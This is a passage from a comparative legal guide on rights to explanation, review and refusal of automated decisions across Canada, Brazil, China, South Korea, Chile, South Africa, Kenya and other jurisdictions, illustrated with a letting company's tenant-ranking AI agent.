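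The person must also get a chance to put their case to a member of staff who is in a position to review the decision. Unlike Colorado's human review, this does not depend on what is commercially reasonable. But section 12.1 sets no training standard for the reviewer or time limit for a reply, and it does not expressly require the reviewer to reconsider the decision. A business that reads the person's letter and sends back the same answer has arguably complied. The opportunity is most useful when the decision rested on a factual mistake, because the reviewer can then see the error at once.

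Two other duties in the act matter for agents. Before a business collects personal information with technology that can profile people, it must tell them it is using that technology, even if a human will make the eventual decision. A business must also assess the privacy effects of any project to acquire, develop or overhaul a system that handles personal information, but it does not have to publish the assessment.

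Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can fine a business up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater, for failing to give the notice or the chance to respond. For offences such as using personal information unlawfully, a court can impose up to C$25 million or 4%. Individuals can also sue, and the court must award punitive damages of at least C$1,000 if the business injured them by infringing their rights intentionally or through gross fault.

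These penalties are far higher than Australia's fines for a defective privacy policy. But a business can avoid the duty by having a person make the decision, as it can under California's rules.

### Ontario: a statement in the job advertisement

Since 1 January 2026, Ontario's Employment Standards Act has required employers with 25 or more employees that publicly advertise a job to disclose in the advertisement any use of AI "to screen, assess or select applicants". The rule applies even if a person makes the final decision.

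The regulations define AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An agent meets that definition, but a scorecard whose points a manager set by hand probably does not, because it only adds them up.

An employer could comply by writing "We use artificial intelligence to screen applications" in the advertisement. It need not name the tool, describe what it assesses, offer an alternative or explain a rejection. The duty is easy to meet, and applicants learn about the AI before they apply, which Quebec's rule does not require. But if most employers come to use some AI in hiring, the sentence will appear in nearly every advertisement and help few applicants choose between jobs. The rule does not cover an agent that searches a CV bank to fill a job the employer never advertises.

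### The federal bill that died

Outside Quebec, most private companies that make automated decisions about customers have no specific duty to explain them. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act, proposed in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required organisations to publish a general account of the automated systems they use to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could significantly affect people. On request, they would also have had to explain a particular result, including the type and source of the personal information used and the reasons or principal factors behind the result.

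This trigger was much closer to the federal Directive's than to Quebec's, because it covered technology that assists human judgment as well as technology that replaces it. If a manager had refused a tenant based on a software recommendation, the tenant could have asked for the reasons behind the recommendation. Another part of the bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated high-impact AI systems.

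The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued and all unfinished government bills lapsed. An earlier attempt, Bill C-11 of 2020, had failed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2021 election. Both bills would have replaced the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000, which lets people see and correct the information an organisation holds about them but has no rule on automated decisions.

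Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, said in 2025 that new privacy legislation was in preparation. A deployer with customers across Canada should check LEGISinfo, Parliament's register of bills, for a successor to Bill C-27. Until one becomes law, the deployer could use that bill's short list of contents for its explanations nationwide, adding the parameters and the chance to respond that Quebec requires.

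## Brazil and China: a right to ask for an explanation

People have had a legal right to ask for an explanation of an automated decision since 2020 in Brazil and since 2021 in China. Canada's Bill C-27 would have let people nationwide ask companies for one. In Brazil and China, the organisation owes the explanation only to someone who asks, so a person who doesn't suspect that software was involved is unlikely to get one. Unlike Brazil, China also requires some companies to register their algorithms with the government.

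### What a Brazilian can ask for

Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), applies to private companies and most public bodies. Article 20 covers decisions that software makes "solely" by automated processing of personal data and that affect a person's interests, including those that define someone's professional, consumer or credit profile (Planalto, 2018). The effect need not be serious, so the article, like Quebec's rule, can cover minor decisions.

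The article has three parts:

1. The person can ask for a review of the decision.
2. The person can ask for "clear and adequate information regarding the criteria and procedures" behind it, in the wording of lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*, an unofficial translation. The organisation may protect its commercial and industrial secrets.
3. If the organisation withholds the information as secret, the data protection authority may audit the processing for discrimination.

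Article 20 sets no deadline for a reply. Article 19 separately gives a person the right to a statement, within 15 days, of where their data came from, which criteria the organisation used and for what purpose. Like Article 20, it protects trade secrets. A refused applicant would do well to make both requests in one letter. If the reply is poor, they can complain to the authority or a consumer protection body, or sue.

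An explanation of "criteria and procedures" describes how a system works but not why it reached a particular result. A Brazilian lender using the scorecard from the first section could answer that it adds up points for income, rental history and length of employment and refuses anyone below a pass mark. The American rules would require the lender to name the main factors behind the particular applicant's refusal.

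For credit, the courts filled part of this gap before the LGPD existed. Under Precedent 550 (2015) of the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, lenders may score people without their consent, but a consumer can ask which personal information counted and where it came from. In the 2014 ruling behind the precedent, the court treated the formula as a business secret. The lender would therefore have to name the three factors and their sources, but could keep the 40, 35 and 25 points secret. In Quebec, where people can ask for the "parameters", the lender would probably have to disclose the points too.

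### Secrecy and the audit

An audit under Article 20 checks for discrimination, but it does not settle whether the information was really secret or whether the company treated the person who complained correctly. Suppose the letting company refuses to tell an applicant how much the bought-in tenant score counted in the ranking. The authority could compare how the agent ranks immigrants and everyone else, but if it found no difference, the applicant would still not know why they were ranked fortieth.

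The power also applies only if the company pleads secrecy, and a vague answer does not count as pleading it. The authority has other powers, including ordering an impact report on a company's data processing, but it needs some reason to investigate.

Still, linking secrecy to inspection is a good idea. A company that claims secrecy in Brazil at least risks an inspection, and the inspector can examine results across many people. In Australia, a company can leave confidential details out of its privacy policy without prompting any such review.

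### How the human reviewer disappeared

Brazil's 2018 data protection law gave people the right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". In December 2018 the president removed those words through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law until Congress votes on it. Congress kept the deletion but added a paragraph requiring a human reviewer. His successor, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed that paragraph in July 2019.

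The president's main reasons for the veto, given in a message reproduced by LegisCompliance (2019), were that human review of every fully automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit-risk analysis, reducing the supply of consumer credit. Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reported that a coalition of civil society groups asked Congress to reverse this veto and at least two others, arguing that the president had disregarded two years of debate among legislators, business and civil society.

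On 2 October 2019, Brazil's Congress let the veto on the review of automated decisions stand. Overriding a veto takes at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, according to *Congresso aprecia vetos presidenciais à Lei nº 13.853/2019*, by the state-owned technology company Serpro. Serpro's report of the vote, *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), concluded that another machine could now carry out the review.

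The argument about start-ups was weak, because the vetoed paragraph required the authority to consider an organisation's nature and size, or the volume of its processing, when it regulated human review. The authority could therefore have set lighter rules for small firms. Only people who asked would have had a review. If a lender's software refused 100,000 applicants a year, 1% of them asked, and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks for one employee. The argument about credit is stronger, because a lender that expects an officer to second-guess its model may decide that marginal applicants aren't worth the trouble.

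Human reviewers may also review decisions poorly. Some respondents to the authority's later consultation said that reviewers have their own biases and tend to trust the machine's logic.

A review by machine may not check whether the first result was wrong. A lender that reruns its scorecard will get the same score, and a letting company that reruns its agent may get a different result, but only by chance. A machine review is useful only if the software takes into account what the person said in their request, such as a corrected employment date or a missing reference. Article 20 does not explicitly require this. An organisation can still use a human reviewer, and it should do so for an agent's decisions.

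### What the Brazilian authority has said so far

The Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), which has since become an agency with the same initials, enforces the LGPD. It consulted the public on AI and automated decisions from 6 November 2024 to 24 January 2025 and received 124 contributions, 70 of them on behalf of organisations that process personal data. Its technical note (ANPD, 2025) summarises the contributors' views without committing the authority to them. According to IAPP's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*, it was still unclear how Article 20 works for real AI systems.

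Three of the disagreements bear directly on agents.

Contributors broadly agreed that a decision falls outside Article 20 only if a person plays a significant part in it, and that merely endorsing the software's result is not enough. Some added that a decision is not automated if a qualified person reviews the model's output and has the final say.

Contributors disagreed about whether Article 20 should cover intermediate decisions. Two wanted it to cover any step that could influence a later one, with the organisation responsible for finding those steps. Others replied that an intermediate step affects nobody.

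They also disagreed about generative AI, which includes the language models inside agents. Some argued that such a model only predicts the next word or phrase, so it doesn't decide anything.

That last argument is too broad, because it would apply equally to a scorecard, which only adds numbers. The decision comes from what the surrounding software does with the output. When the letting company's agent writes an instruction to close a file and the software closes it, the applicant loses the chance of a flat.

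The argument about intermediate steps is more serious, but it doesn't cover the 120 files the agent closed as incomplete. No later step followed, so for those applicants the closure was the decision. The 269 people the agent ranked too low are a closer case. The company could say that its manager made the only decision by choosing from the ranking, but the manager opened only 11 files and can hardly have taken a significant part in refusing applications they never saw. The safer reading is that all 389 can ask for a review.

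The draft of ANPD's *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* schedules an impact analysis on the review of automated decisions for the first half of 2028 and a public consultation for the second half, but no final approval in either year. A binding regulation is therefore unlikely before 2029. The draft leaves open when, if ever, to require human intervention. One contributor to the earlier consultation had advised the authority not to address human intervention, because the law doesn't mention it. A separate item on people's rights in general, including Article 20, is due for approval in the first half of 2027 and may at least settle deadlines and procedures. ANPD (2026) invited comments on the draft until 16 October. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, wrote in November that regulations essential to the LGPD were still pending as the authority's first president left office.

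In the meantime, the courts have gone furthest. The draft agenda mentions rulings, some from higher courts, in cases about transport apps. In one of these rulings, from 2024, the Superior Court of Justice accepted that a driver removed from a ride-hailing app could ask for a review under Article 20.

### Bill 2338/2023

The Senate passed a general AI law, bill 2338/2023, in December 2024. Its text would give people affected by a high-risk system three rights:

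- an explanation of the system's decision, recommendation or prediction
- a way to contest it and have it reviewed
- human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

The first of these would change the most because it covers recommendations and predictions. An applicant could ask for an explanation even if a manager had made the final choice, a right Article 20 doesn't provide. The third would restore part of what the 2019 veto removed, though an organisation could dispute what is required by citing the phrase about the state of the technology.

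The bill then stalled in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and made the vote depend on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

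Unlike the Canadian bill, this one should survive a change of legislature, because bills that come from the Senate do not lapse when a new Chamber takes office. The Chamber can still rewrite it, and any changes would go back to the Senate. For now, a deployer should follow Article 20 and treat the rights in the bill as an indication of what the law may later require.

TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on consumers' rights in AI in June. The bill includes a right to human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination.

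### China: Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect on 1 November 2021. Article 24, as translated in Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13 - 37)*, sets two kinds of duty. Some apply to every automated decision, whether or not anyone complains. The organisation must make the decision-making transparent and the results fair and just. It may not set unreasonably different prices or other transaction terms for different people, a rule the Australian shop with the A$35 and A$100 books would have difficulty meeting. If it uses automated decisions for marketing, it must offer either an option that does not rely on personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

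When an automated decision significantly affects a person's rights and interests, that person can require the organisation to explain it and can refuse a decision made only by automated means.

The word "only" qualifies the right to refuse but not the right to an explanation, so on a natural reading, someone can ask for an explanation even if a person also took part in the decision. In the letting example, the 389 people whose files nobody opened could use both rights. The applicant the manager turned down could ask for an explanation of the software's part but could not refuse the decision, because it was not fully automated.

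Wang notes in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that no national legislation defines automated administrative decisions, meaning those made by public bodies. Article 73 of the PIPL does define "automated decision-making", though Wang says the law leaves it undefined. The definition covers using a computer program to automatically analyse or assess a person's habits, interests, or financial, health, credit or other circumstances, and to make decisions. An agent that reads payslips and ranks tenants meets this definition as clearly as a scorecard does.

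The right to refuse is the least clear part of the article, which sets no deadline for refusing and does not specify what must happen next. If an applicant refuses the ranking before the flats are let, the manager could read their file, but would somehow have to compare it with the 279 files the agent ranked. If the applicant refuses afterwards, there may be no flat left. California's opt-out rule is clearer because it requires the business to give notice in advance and to decide another way if someone opts out.

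China imposes a stronger duty of fair results than Brazil. According to China Justice Observer, platforms are responsible for what their algorithms do and cannot argue in their defense that technology is neutral. Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD has no equivalent, although the law forbids discriminatory processing in general terms.

An organisation must also assess the impact on people's personal information before it starts making automated decisions, and keep the records for at least three years, as Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) notes. Unlike a Canadian federal department, it does not have to publish the assessment.

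Consent can matter more than Article 24 for an agent that widens its own searches. China Daily's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires an organisation that relies on consent to obtain it again whenever the purpose or method of processing, or the category of personal information, changes. An agent that starts reading applicants' social media posts has probably added a category. The organisation would have to spot that in advance, which in practice means restricting the agent to sources that applicants have already agreed to.

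China's national standard GB/T 45392-2025 offers organisations more detail, but it is recommended rather than compulsory. Its draft included guidelines on informing people about automated decisions (Mok, 2023, *Legislation roundup*).

### The algorithm register

China's filing system comes from the 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation, not from Article 24. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with three other bodies. The provisions govern online services that use algorithms to generate content, push personalised material, rank or select items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make scheduling decisions.

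A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes" or can mobilise the public. This test is concerned with what people read and organise around, and has little to do with automated decisions such as loan refusals. Later rules extended filing to providers of synthetic media and generative AI services that meet the same test.

The provider has ten working days from launch to submit:

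- its name and the form of the service
- the field in which it uses the algorithm, and the algorithm's type
- a report assessing the algorithm's safety
- the text it proposes to make public.

If the filing is complete, the CAC or its provincial office must register the algorithm within 30 working days, issue a number and publish an entry. The provider then displays the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the entry. The published text briefly describes the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the provider uses it and what it is for. The regulator does not publish the safety report.

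A food-delivery platform that has filed its dispatch algorithm might state in the public entry that the algorithm matches orders to couriers by location, expected delivery time and current load. That is a reasonable standing description, and more specific than many privacy policies, but a courier couldn't learn from it why their orders halved last week. To find out, the courier needs an individual right to an explanation, either under Article 24 or under the similar duty in the 2022 provisions to explain an algorithm's major effects on a user's rights.

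The letting company would probably not appear in the register. Its agent works inside the business and has no audience to influence, and the generative AI rules exempt organisations that do not offer generative AI services to the public. If the company's supplier sells the same agent as a public service, the supplier may have to file. A provider that builds a public application on somebody else's registered model must display that model's name and filing number. An applicant could then learn which model was used, but not the criteria it was given.

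Providers must update an entry within ten working days when the filed information changes, but a change in the system's behaviour does not by itself trigger this duty. If an agent gains access to a new database, its filed name, field and type stay the same, much as the answers to the Canadian questionnaire do. Only the safety report and the public description would need revising, and only if the provider decides the change is big enough.

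### Official documents on agents

Chinese policy since 2025 has mainly encouraged the use of agents. The "AI Plus" opinions, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the adoption of new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They create no duty to explain an agent's decision. The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 does not create one either. It commits the state to better AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives individuals no new rights. The labelling rules in force since September 2025 require people to be told when AI generated a piece of content, but not when software refused their application.

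None of this changes Article 24, because the PIPL is a statute and ranks above opinions, ministry measures and technical standards. They cannot take away a person's right to an explanation, but they can add filing or design requirements for agents, so a deployer should check the CAC's notices before launch. As agents spread, Article 24 will cover more decisions without any amendment.

### Who can demand information

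| Who | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | Criteria and procedures, on request, unless secret; a review, possibly by machine | An explanation, on request, if the effect is significant; refusal of a fully automated decision |
| The regulator | An audit for discrimination if the organisation pleads secrecy; an impact report on demand | Filings and safety reports for services that can influence the public; inspections; impact assessments held by the organisation |
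| The public | Public bodies' descriptions of how they process data; nothing specific from companies | The register's short entries |

Both countries let individuals and regulators demand information, but in a different order. In Brazil, the authority's special audit power arises when a company refuses a request, so what the authority learns about automated decisions depends heavily on people complaining. In China, the regulator receives documents about a filed service at launch, before anyone has complained. It can also make an organisation commission an outside audit if it finds serious risks. Since May 2025, organisations that handle the data of more than 10 million people have had to audit their own compliance at least every two years. These audits cover automated decisions.

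The Chinese arrangement gives the state a clearer view of the largest platforms, but a tenant refused in Shanghai does not necessarily learn more than one refused in São Paulo. Under the two articles alone, neither gets advance notice that software will rank them, and both have to know what to ask. The tenant in Shanghai has the better right on paper, because Article 24 has no express exception for trade secrets and covers decisions in which a person took part. The tenant in São Paulo can cite published court rulings that uphold a request, and has an authority that consults the public on which rules to write next.

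## South Korea, Chile, South Africa and other countries

South Korea, like Brazil and China, lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision. It also requires organisations to publish their criteria beforehand and specifies what must happen after someone refuses a decision. Chile, South Africa and Kenya follow the European model more closely but offer different remedies. Singapore, Japan, India and New Zealand have no binding rule of this kind and rely on guidance or general law.

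### South Korea: who can refuse a decision

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) covers decisions that an organisation makes by processing personal information with a "completely automated system", including an AI system. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, describes these as final decisions with no substantive human intervention. The rights took effect on 15 March 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily. In the official translation, the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act*, the article has three main parts:

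- A person can refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties.
- A person can ask for an explanation of the decision.
- The organisation must publish its criteria and procedures where people can easily find them.

The right to refuse does not apply if the organisation relies on the person's consent, on a legal requirement, or on the need to make or perform a contract with them. Those three grounds cover much of what companies do with customers' data. A Korean letting company could argue that it ranks applicants in order to prepare the lease they asked for, and it might not need that argument if its application form also asked for their consent. If either ground applied, none of the 389 people rejected unseen could refuse the decision, but all of them could still ask for an explanation, because the exceptions limit only the right to refuse.

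If a person has the right, the organisation must stop applying the decision to them or have a human reprocess the case, unless it has a compelling reason not to. It must then tell them the result.

### What a Korean explanation contains

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* requires an explanation to be concise and meaningful. The explanation must include the result, the main types of personal information used, the main criteria (such as how each type of information affected the decision), and the procedure.

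A Korean landlord who chose tenants with the scorecard from the first section would tell refused applicants that their application failed, that the decision used their income, rental history and length of employment, and how much each counted. The landlord would also explain that the software added up the points and compared the total with a pass mark. The decree does not specify whether "how much" means the exact 40, 35 and 25 points. But it ties the list to "the relevant automated decision", so a general description of the scorecard would probably not be enough. Someone who uses an agent has more to report, because the procedure may differ between applicants. If the agent looked up court records for only one applicant in ten, the explanations given to those applicants should mention the records.

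For a decision without a significant effect, the organisation may simply repeat parts of its published statement.

People can also ask for a review and send an opinion or extra personal information. The organisation must consider whether it can take this into account and tell them the outcome. For example, an applicant whose file the agent closed as incomplete could send the missing payslip. Brazil's right of review does not expressly require this.

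The organisation has 30 days to respond and can extend the deadline twice, by up to 30 days each time, if it has good reasons. An applicant for a flat may wait up to 90 days for an answer, and someone else will probably be living there by then.

The published statement must cover:

- the fact that the organisation makes automated decisions, their purpose and whom they affect
- the main types of personal information and how they relate to the decisions
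- what the process takes into account and how it handles the information
- any use of sensitive information or of data about children under 14, with the purpose
- how to refuse a decision or ask for an explanation.

Organisations normally publish this on a website and may use video or pictures to make it clearer. PIPA also forbids them from making requests harder to submit than the process they used to collect the person's information. For example, a company that takes applications through an app could not require people to send their refusal of an automated decision by post.

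Article 37-2 excludes two large groups of decisions. The first is credit evaluations, which come under Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, a provision Baker McKenzie describes as similar. The second is fully automated decisions by public authorities. According to APC, a network of digital rights groups, authorities have a separate power to issue these decisions, except where the law leaves them discretion. A person whose benefit claim is refused by an official system under fixed rules therefore has to use the ordinary routes of appeal, whereas Canada's Directive gives people affected by such systems much more protection.

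### Who gets notice under the AI Basic Act

Since 22 January 2026, South Korea has had a general AI law in force, the AI Basic Act, together with a decree that fills in the details, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 31 requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service is based on generative or "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if it is likely to significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and operates in a listed field, such as hiring, loan review or public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for a service. An agent built on a language model is generative AI, so the notice duty can apply to it in any field.

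Article 31 requires notice only to users. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, users are those who receive AI products or services, and the act does not regulate them. A letting company that buys an agent to choose its tenants seems to be the user, so the seller has to tell the company that the agent runs on AI, which the company already knows. The applicants neither bought the agent nor use it, so nobody owes them a notice.

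The act may still help them indirectly. Providers of high-impact AI must prepare a plan for explaining the system's results, its main criteria and an overview of its training data, as far as technically feasible. A deployer could use that material in the explanations it owes under PIPA. Fines can reach 30 million won (about US$20,000), but the government is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration.

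### The privacy regulator's guidance on agents

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which enforces PIPA, had not issued its guidance on agents by 7 December 2026. It first planned to prepare standards in June, according to Digital Today. At a press meeting on 7 December, its chair, Song Kyung-hee, said the guide was in its final stages and would appear that month, as Ahn (2026) reported for the news site iNews24. Song said an agent should access only the minimum information it needs for its task, because going further could amount to collecting data beyond what the person agreed to. The guide will explain how existing law applies to agents, though Song acknowledged that some points will need new rules.

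For the guide, Kim Byung-pil of the university KAIST surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI about their agents (Choi, 2026). Eight said it was unclear what status each participant has and who is responsible, and seven were unsure how much of their own authority users can delegate to an agent. The first question matters for Article 37-2, which requires the "personal information controller" to give the explanation. If a letting company, its software supplier and a records service all handle an applicant's data, they need to settle which of them is the controller.

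Most of the organisations had a person approve an agent's high-impact actions, such as making payments, changing personal data, sending data outside the organisation or changing access permissions. These approvals prevent leaks and unauthorised transactions but would not necessarily catch a refusal, since an agent can rank someone fortieth without taking any of those actions. Kim's examples covered writing software, searching internal documents and customer support, which may explain why refusals are missing.

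The PIPC is also reconsidering the law. In a consultation it opened in August, PIPC (2026) argued that rules based on consent work poorly for agents, because an agent plans its own workflow and may need fresh consent whenever it connects to another service. If a reform made organisations rely less on consent, more people might be able to refuse automated decisions, depending on which legal ground replaced it. The PIPC plans to announce its proposals by the end of the year.

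### Chile, South Africa and Kenya

Chile's Law 21.719, published in December 2024, overhauls the country's 1999 data protection law and is due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Its new Article 8 bis gives people the right to object to, and not be subject to, decisions based on automated processing that have legal effects or affect them significantly. Exceptions cover contracts, express consent and decisions that another law authorises with safeguards. Even when an exception applies, the organisation must protect the person's right to information, an explanation, human intervention, a chance to give their view and a review. A Chilean letting company therefore could not use a consent box to avoid human involvement, as a Korean one might.

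The Chilean article also does not include the word "solely", which the European rule does, so on its face it could cover decisions by a manager who almost always accepts the software's recommendation. A court or the new data protection agency may still interpret it as having the same limit as the European rule, but until one does, a deployer should give explanations in those cases too.

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act has been in force since 1 July 2020, and organisations had a year to comply. It prohibits decisions that have legal consequences for a person or substantially affect them, if the decisions are based solely on automated processing intended to build a profile of that person, for example of their creditworthiness, reliability, health or performance at work. The act protects companies as well as people, so a small firm can also rely on section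 71 if a lender's software refuses it a loan.

The rule covers only processing meant to profile the person, so it may not cover some of an agent's decisions. The 269 applicants whom the agent ranked too low have a good case that it was judging their reliability as tenants. The 120 whose files it closed over a missing document have a weaker case, because it was assessing the file rather than the person.

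An organisation may make such a decision in connection with a contract if it has met the person's request, as when a lender grants the loan. If it refuses, it must let the person make representations and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so. "Our software assessed your application" is not enough, because it gives the person nothing to dispute. Section 71 does not, however, expressly require a human to read these representations.

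Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authority. But section 35 requires the organisation to notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision solely by automated means. The person can then ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing, and it must tell them in writing what it did. Regulations made in 2021 also require it to give meaningful information about the logic involved.

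This is the best of the three remedies for the 389 people refused unseen, because each would get a letter without having to ask for it. Its weakness is that the act allows a "reasonable period" for the reply and sets no number of days.

### Which laws require software to decide alone

The Philippines and Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own data protection law, also follow the European trigger. In the Philippines, people have a qualified right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and a right to know about automated processing, according to Baker McKenzie's country entry. The National Privacy Commission (2024) also requires people with the necessary competence and authority to intervene in high-risk automated decisions. In Abu Dhabi Global Market, organisations must follow the rule without people having to invoke it (ADGM's *Data subject rights*, 2025).

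| Place and rule | Trigger | Must software decide alone? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, PIPA | Completely automated decision; significant effect needed for refusal | Yes | Explanation, review, sometimes refusal |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Product or service based on generative or high-impact AI | No | Advance notice to users |
| Chile | Decision based on automated processing, with legal or significant effects | Not on the wording | Explanation, human intervention, review |
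| South Africa | Decision based on automated profiling, with legal or substantial effects | Yes | Information about the logic; chance to respond |
| Kenya | Automated decision with legal or significant effects | Yes | Written notice; reconsideration or a new decision |
| Philippines | Automated decision with legal or significant effects | Yes | Information; human review |
| Abu Dhabi Global Market | Automated decision with legal effects | Yes | Organisation must not make the decision that way |

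Chile and the AI Basic Act are the exceptions. The others have the same gap as the rules in Quebec and Brazil.

### Countries that rely on guidance or general law

Malaysia's rules on automated decisions and profiling are in a guideline launched on 30 April 2026. An official said it was meant to keep a human element where AI takes part in decisions (The Star's *JPDP rolls out new guidelines to strengthen data protection, including AI use*, 2026). The threshold is a decision that affects someone's legal position or significantly affects them, for example by changing their choices or excluding them, according to Rajah & Tann's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*.

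Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act has no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision. In March 2024 the country's privacy regulator published advisory guidelines on AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The guidelines suggest that organisations asking for consent describe the feature that needs the data, the types of data, and which data are more likely to influence the result. Singapore also has a voluntary framework for AI agents. The government has preferred voluntary tools because it wants to learn how the technology behaves before setting rules that could hold back useful products.

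Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use, and it has no penalties for companies that fail to explain a decision. The government argued that existing statutes and guidelines could deal with most harms, and that Japan was behind other countries in using AI.

India's government took a similar position in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, concluding that existing laws could address many of the risks without a separate AI act. One relevant provision of its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires an organisation to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them for a decision affecting the person. This would help a tenant with a wrong eviction record if the tenant found out about it.

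New Zealand's government chose a "light-touch" approach in 2024, relying on existing law to encourage businesses to adopt AI. Many public agencies have signed its Algorithm Charter, a voluntary promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions. The Official Information Act 1982 is stronger because it lets a person ask a public body for written reasons for a decision about them, whether an official or a program made it. People have no equivalent general right to reasons from a private landlord or employer.

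Existing law addresses some harms better than others. Discrimination law and accuracy duties apply to software without amendment, and New Zealand's right to reasons shows that an old, general rule can serve the same purpose as a new one. But where people have no right to reasons, a refused applicant has to prove discrimination or error without knowing what the software considered. Governments that want to avoid burdening new technology could extend a general right to reasons to private decisions about housing, credit and jobs, which would cover AI agents without mentioning them.

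Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has gone furthest on AI agents. A non-binding guide from August 2026, PCPD (2026), advises organisations to explain their use of agentic AI in both their privacy policy and the statement they give people when collecting personal data. A letting company, for example, could follow it by adding a paragraph to its application form and another to its privacy policy.

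## Deciding which of an agent's steps are covered decisions

Before an organisation can explain its use of an agent, as Hong Kong's guide advises, it has to work out which parts of the agent's work the law covers. This is easy with a scorecard, because only the calculation matters. It is harder with the letting company's agent, which can change an applicant's result at six points before the manager chooses. Many applicants drop out before reaching the later points.

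### From a list of steps to a legal test

The following procedure suits any of the laws described so far, because the legal test comes last:

1. List every point at which the agent's work can change someone's outcome.
2. For each point, establish who or what settles the matter.
3. Group people by the route they took, and apply the law's trigger to each route.

As a first step, Rountree and colleagues advise Australian organisations to check every program they use in decisions, including other companies' tools, against the three statutory conditions. This is a good start, but an inventory of programs would list an agent only once, however many steps it takes. It is better to work backwards from the results. If someone did not get a flat, the organisation can look for the last moment at which a different event would have left them with a chance of getting it, and then for the moment before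 that. The agent's logs show what has happened, and its permissions show what else could happen.

| Point | What can change | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking papers | Whether the file counts as complete | Agent |
| Asking for missing papers | Whom it asks, how clearly, and how long they have | Agent |
| Closing a file | The applicant drops out | Agent |
| Looking up records | What evidence counts | Agent |
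| Using the tenant score | How much the score weighs | Supplier's model sets the score; agent weighs it |
| Ranking | Whose file the manager is likely to open | Agent |
| Choosing tenants | Who gets a flat | Manager, for 11 files |

Singapore's voluntary framework for agents helps with the second step. The government launched it in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which takes in comments from more than 60 companies. The framework separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can choose its own steps. Autonomy depends partly on how closely people are involved, and there are four levels:

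- a person reviews and approves every action
- a person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps
- the agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails
- the agent works alone, and people may audit it afterwards.

One agent can operate at different levels for different people. The letting company's agent was at the third level for the 10 applicants it recommended, since a manager approves the tenants. It was at the fourth level for the 120 people whose files it closed, and nobody audited those closures. The company would probably put the agent at the third level for everyone, but a company that assigns its agent a single level will misjudge which laws apply.

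The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a large payment. Staff can easily reopen a closed file, but for the applicant the closure becomes irreversible once the last flat has gone. The list of points should therefore record each step's effect on the applicant as well as on the company's systems.

### One case under four wordings

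Most triggers resemble one of four wordings. "Solely automated" is shorthand for the rules in Quebec, Brazil, South Korea, South Africa and Kenya, whose exact words differ. "Key factor" comes from the Australian explanatory memorandum, "materially influence" from Colorado's act, and "substantially replaces" from California's regulations. The table assumes the letting company meets each law's other conditions, such as California's size threshold.

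| Group | Solely automated | Key factor | Materially influence | Substantially replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 closed as incomplete | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 269 ranked, never opened | Probably, but open to dispute | Yes | Yes | Probably |
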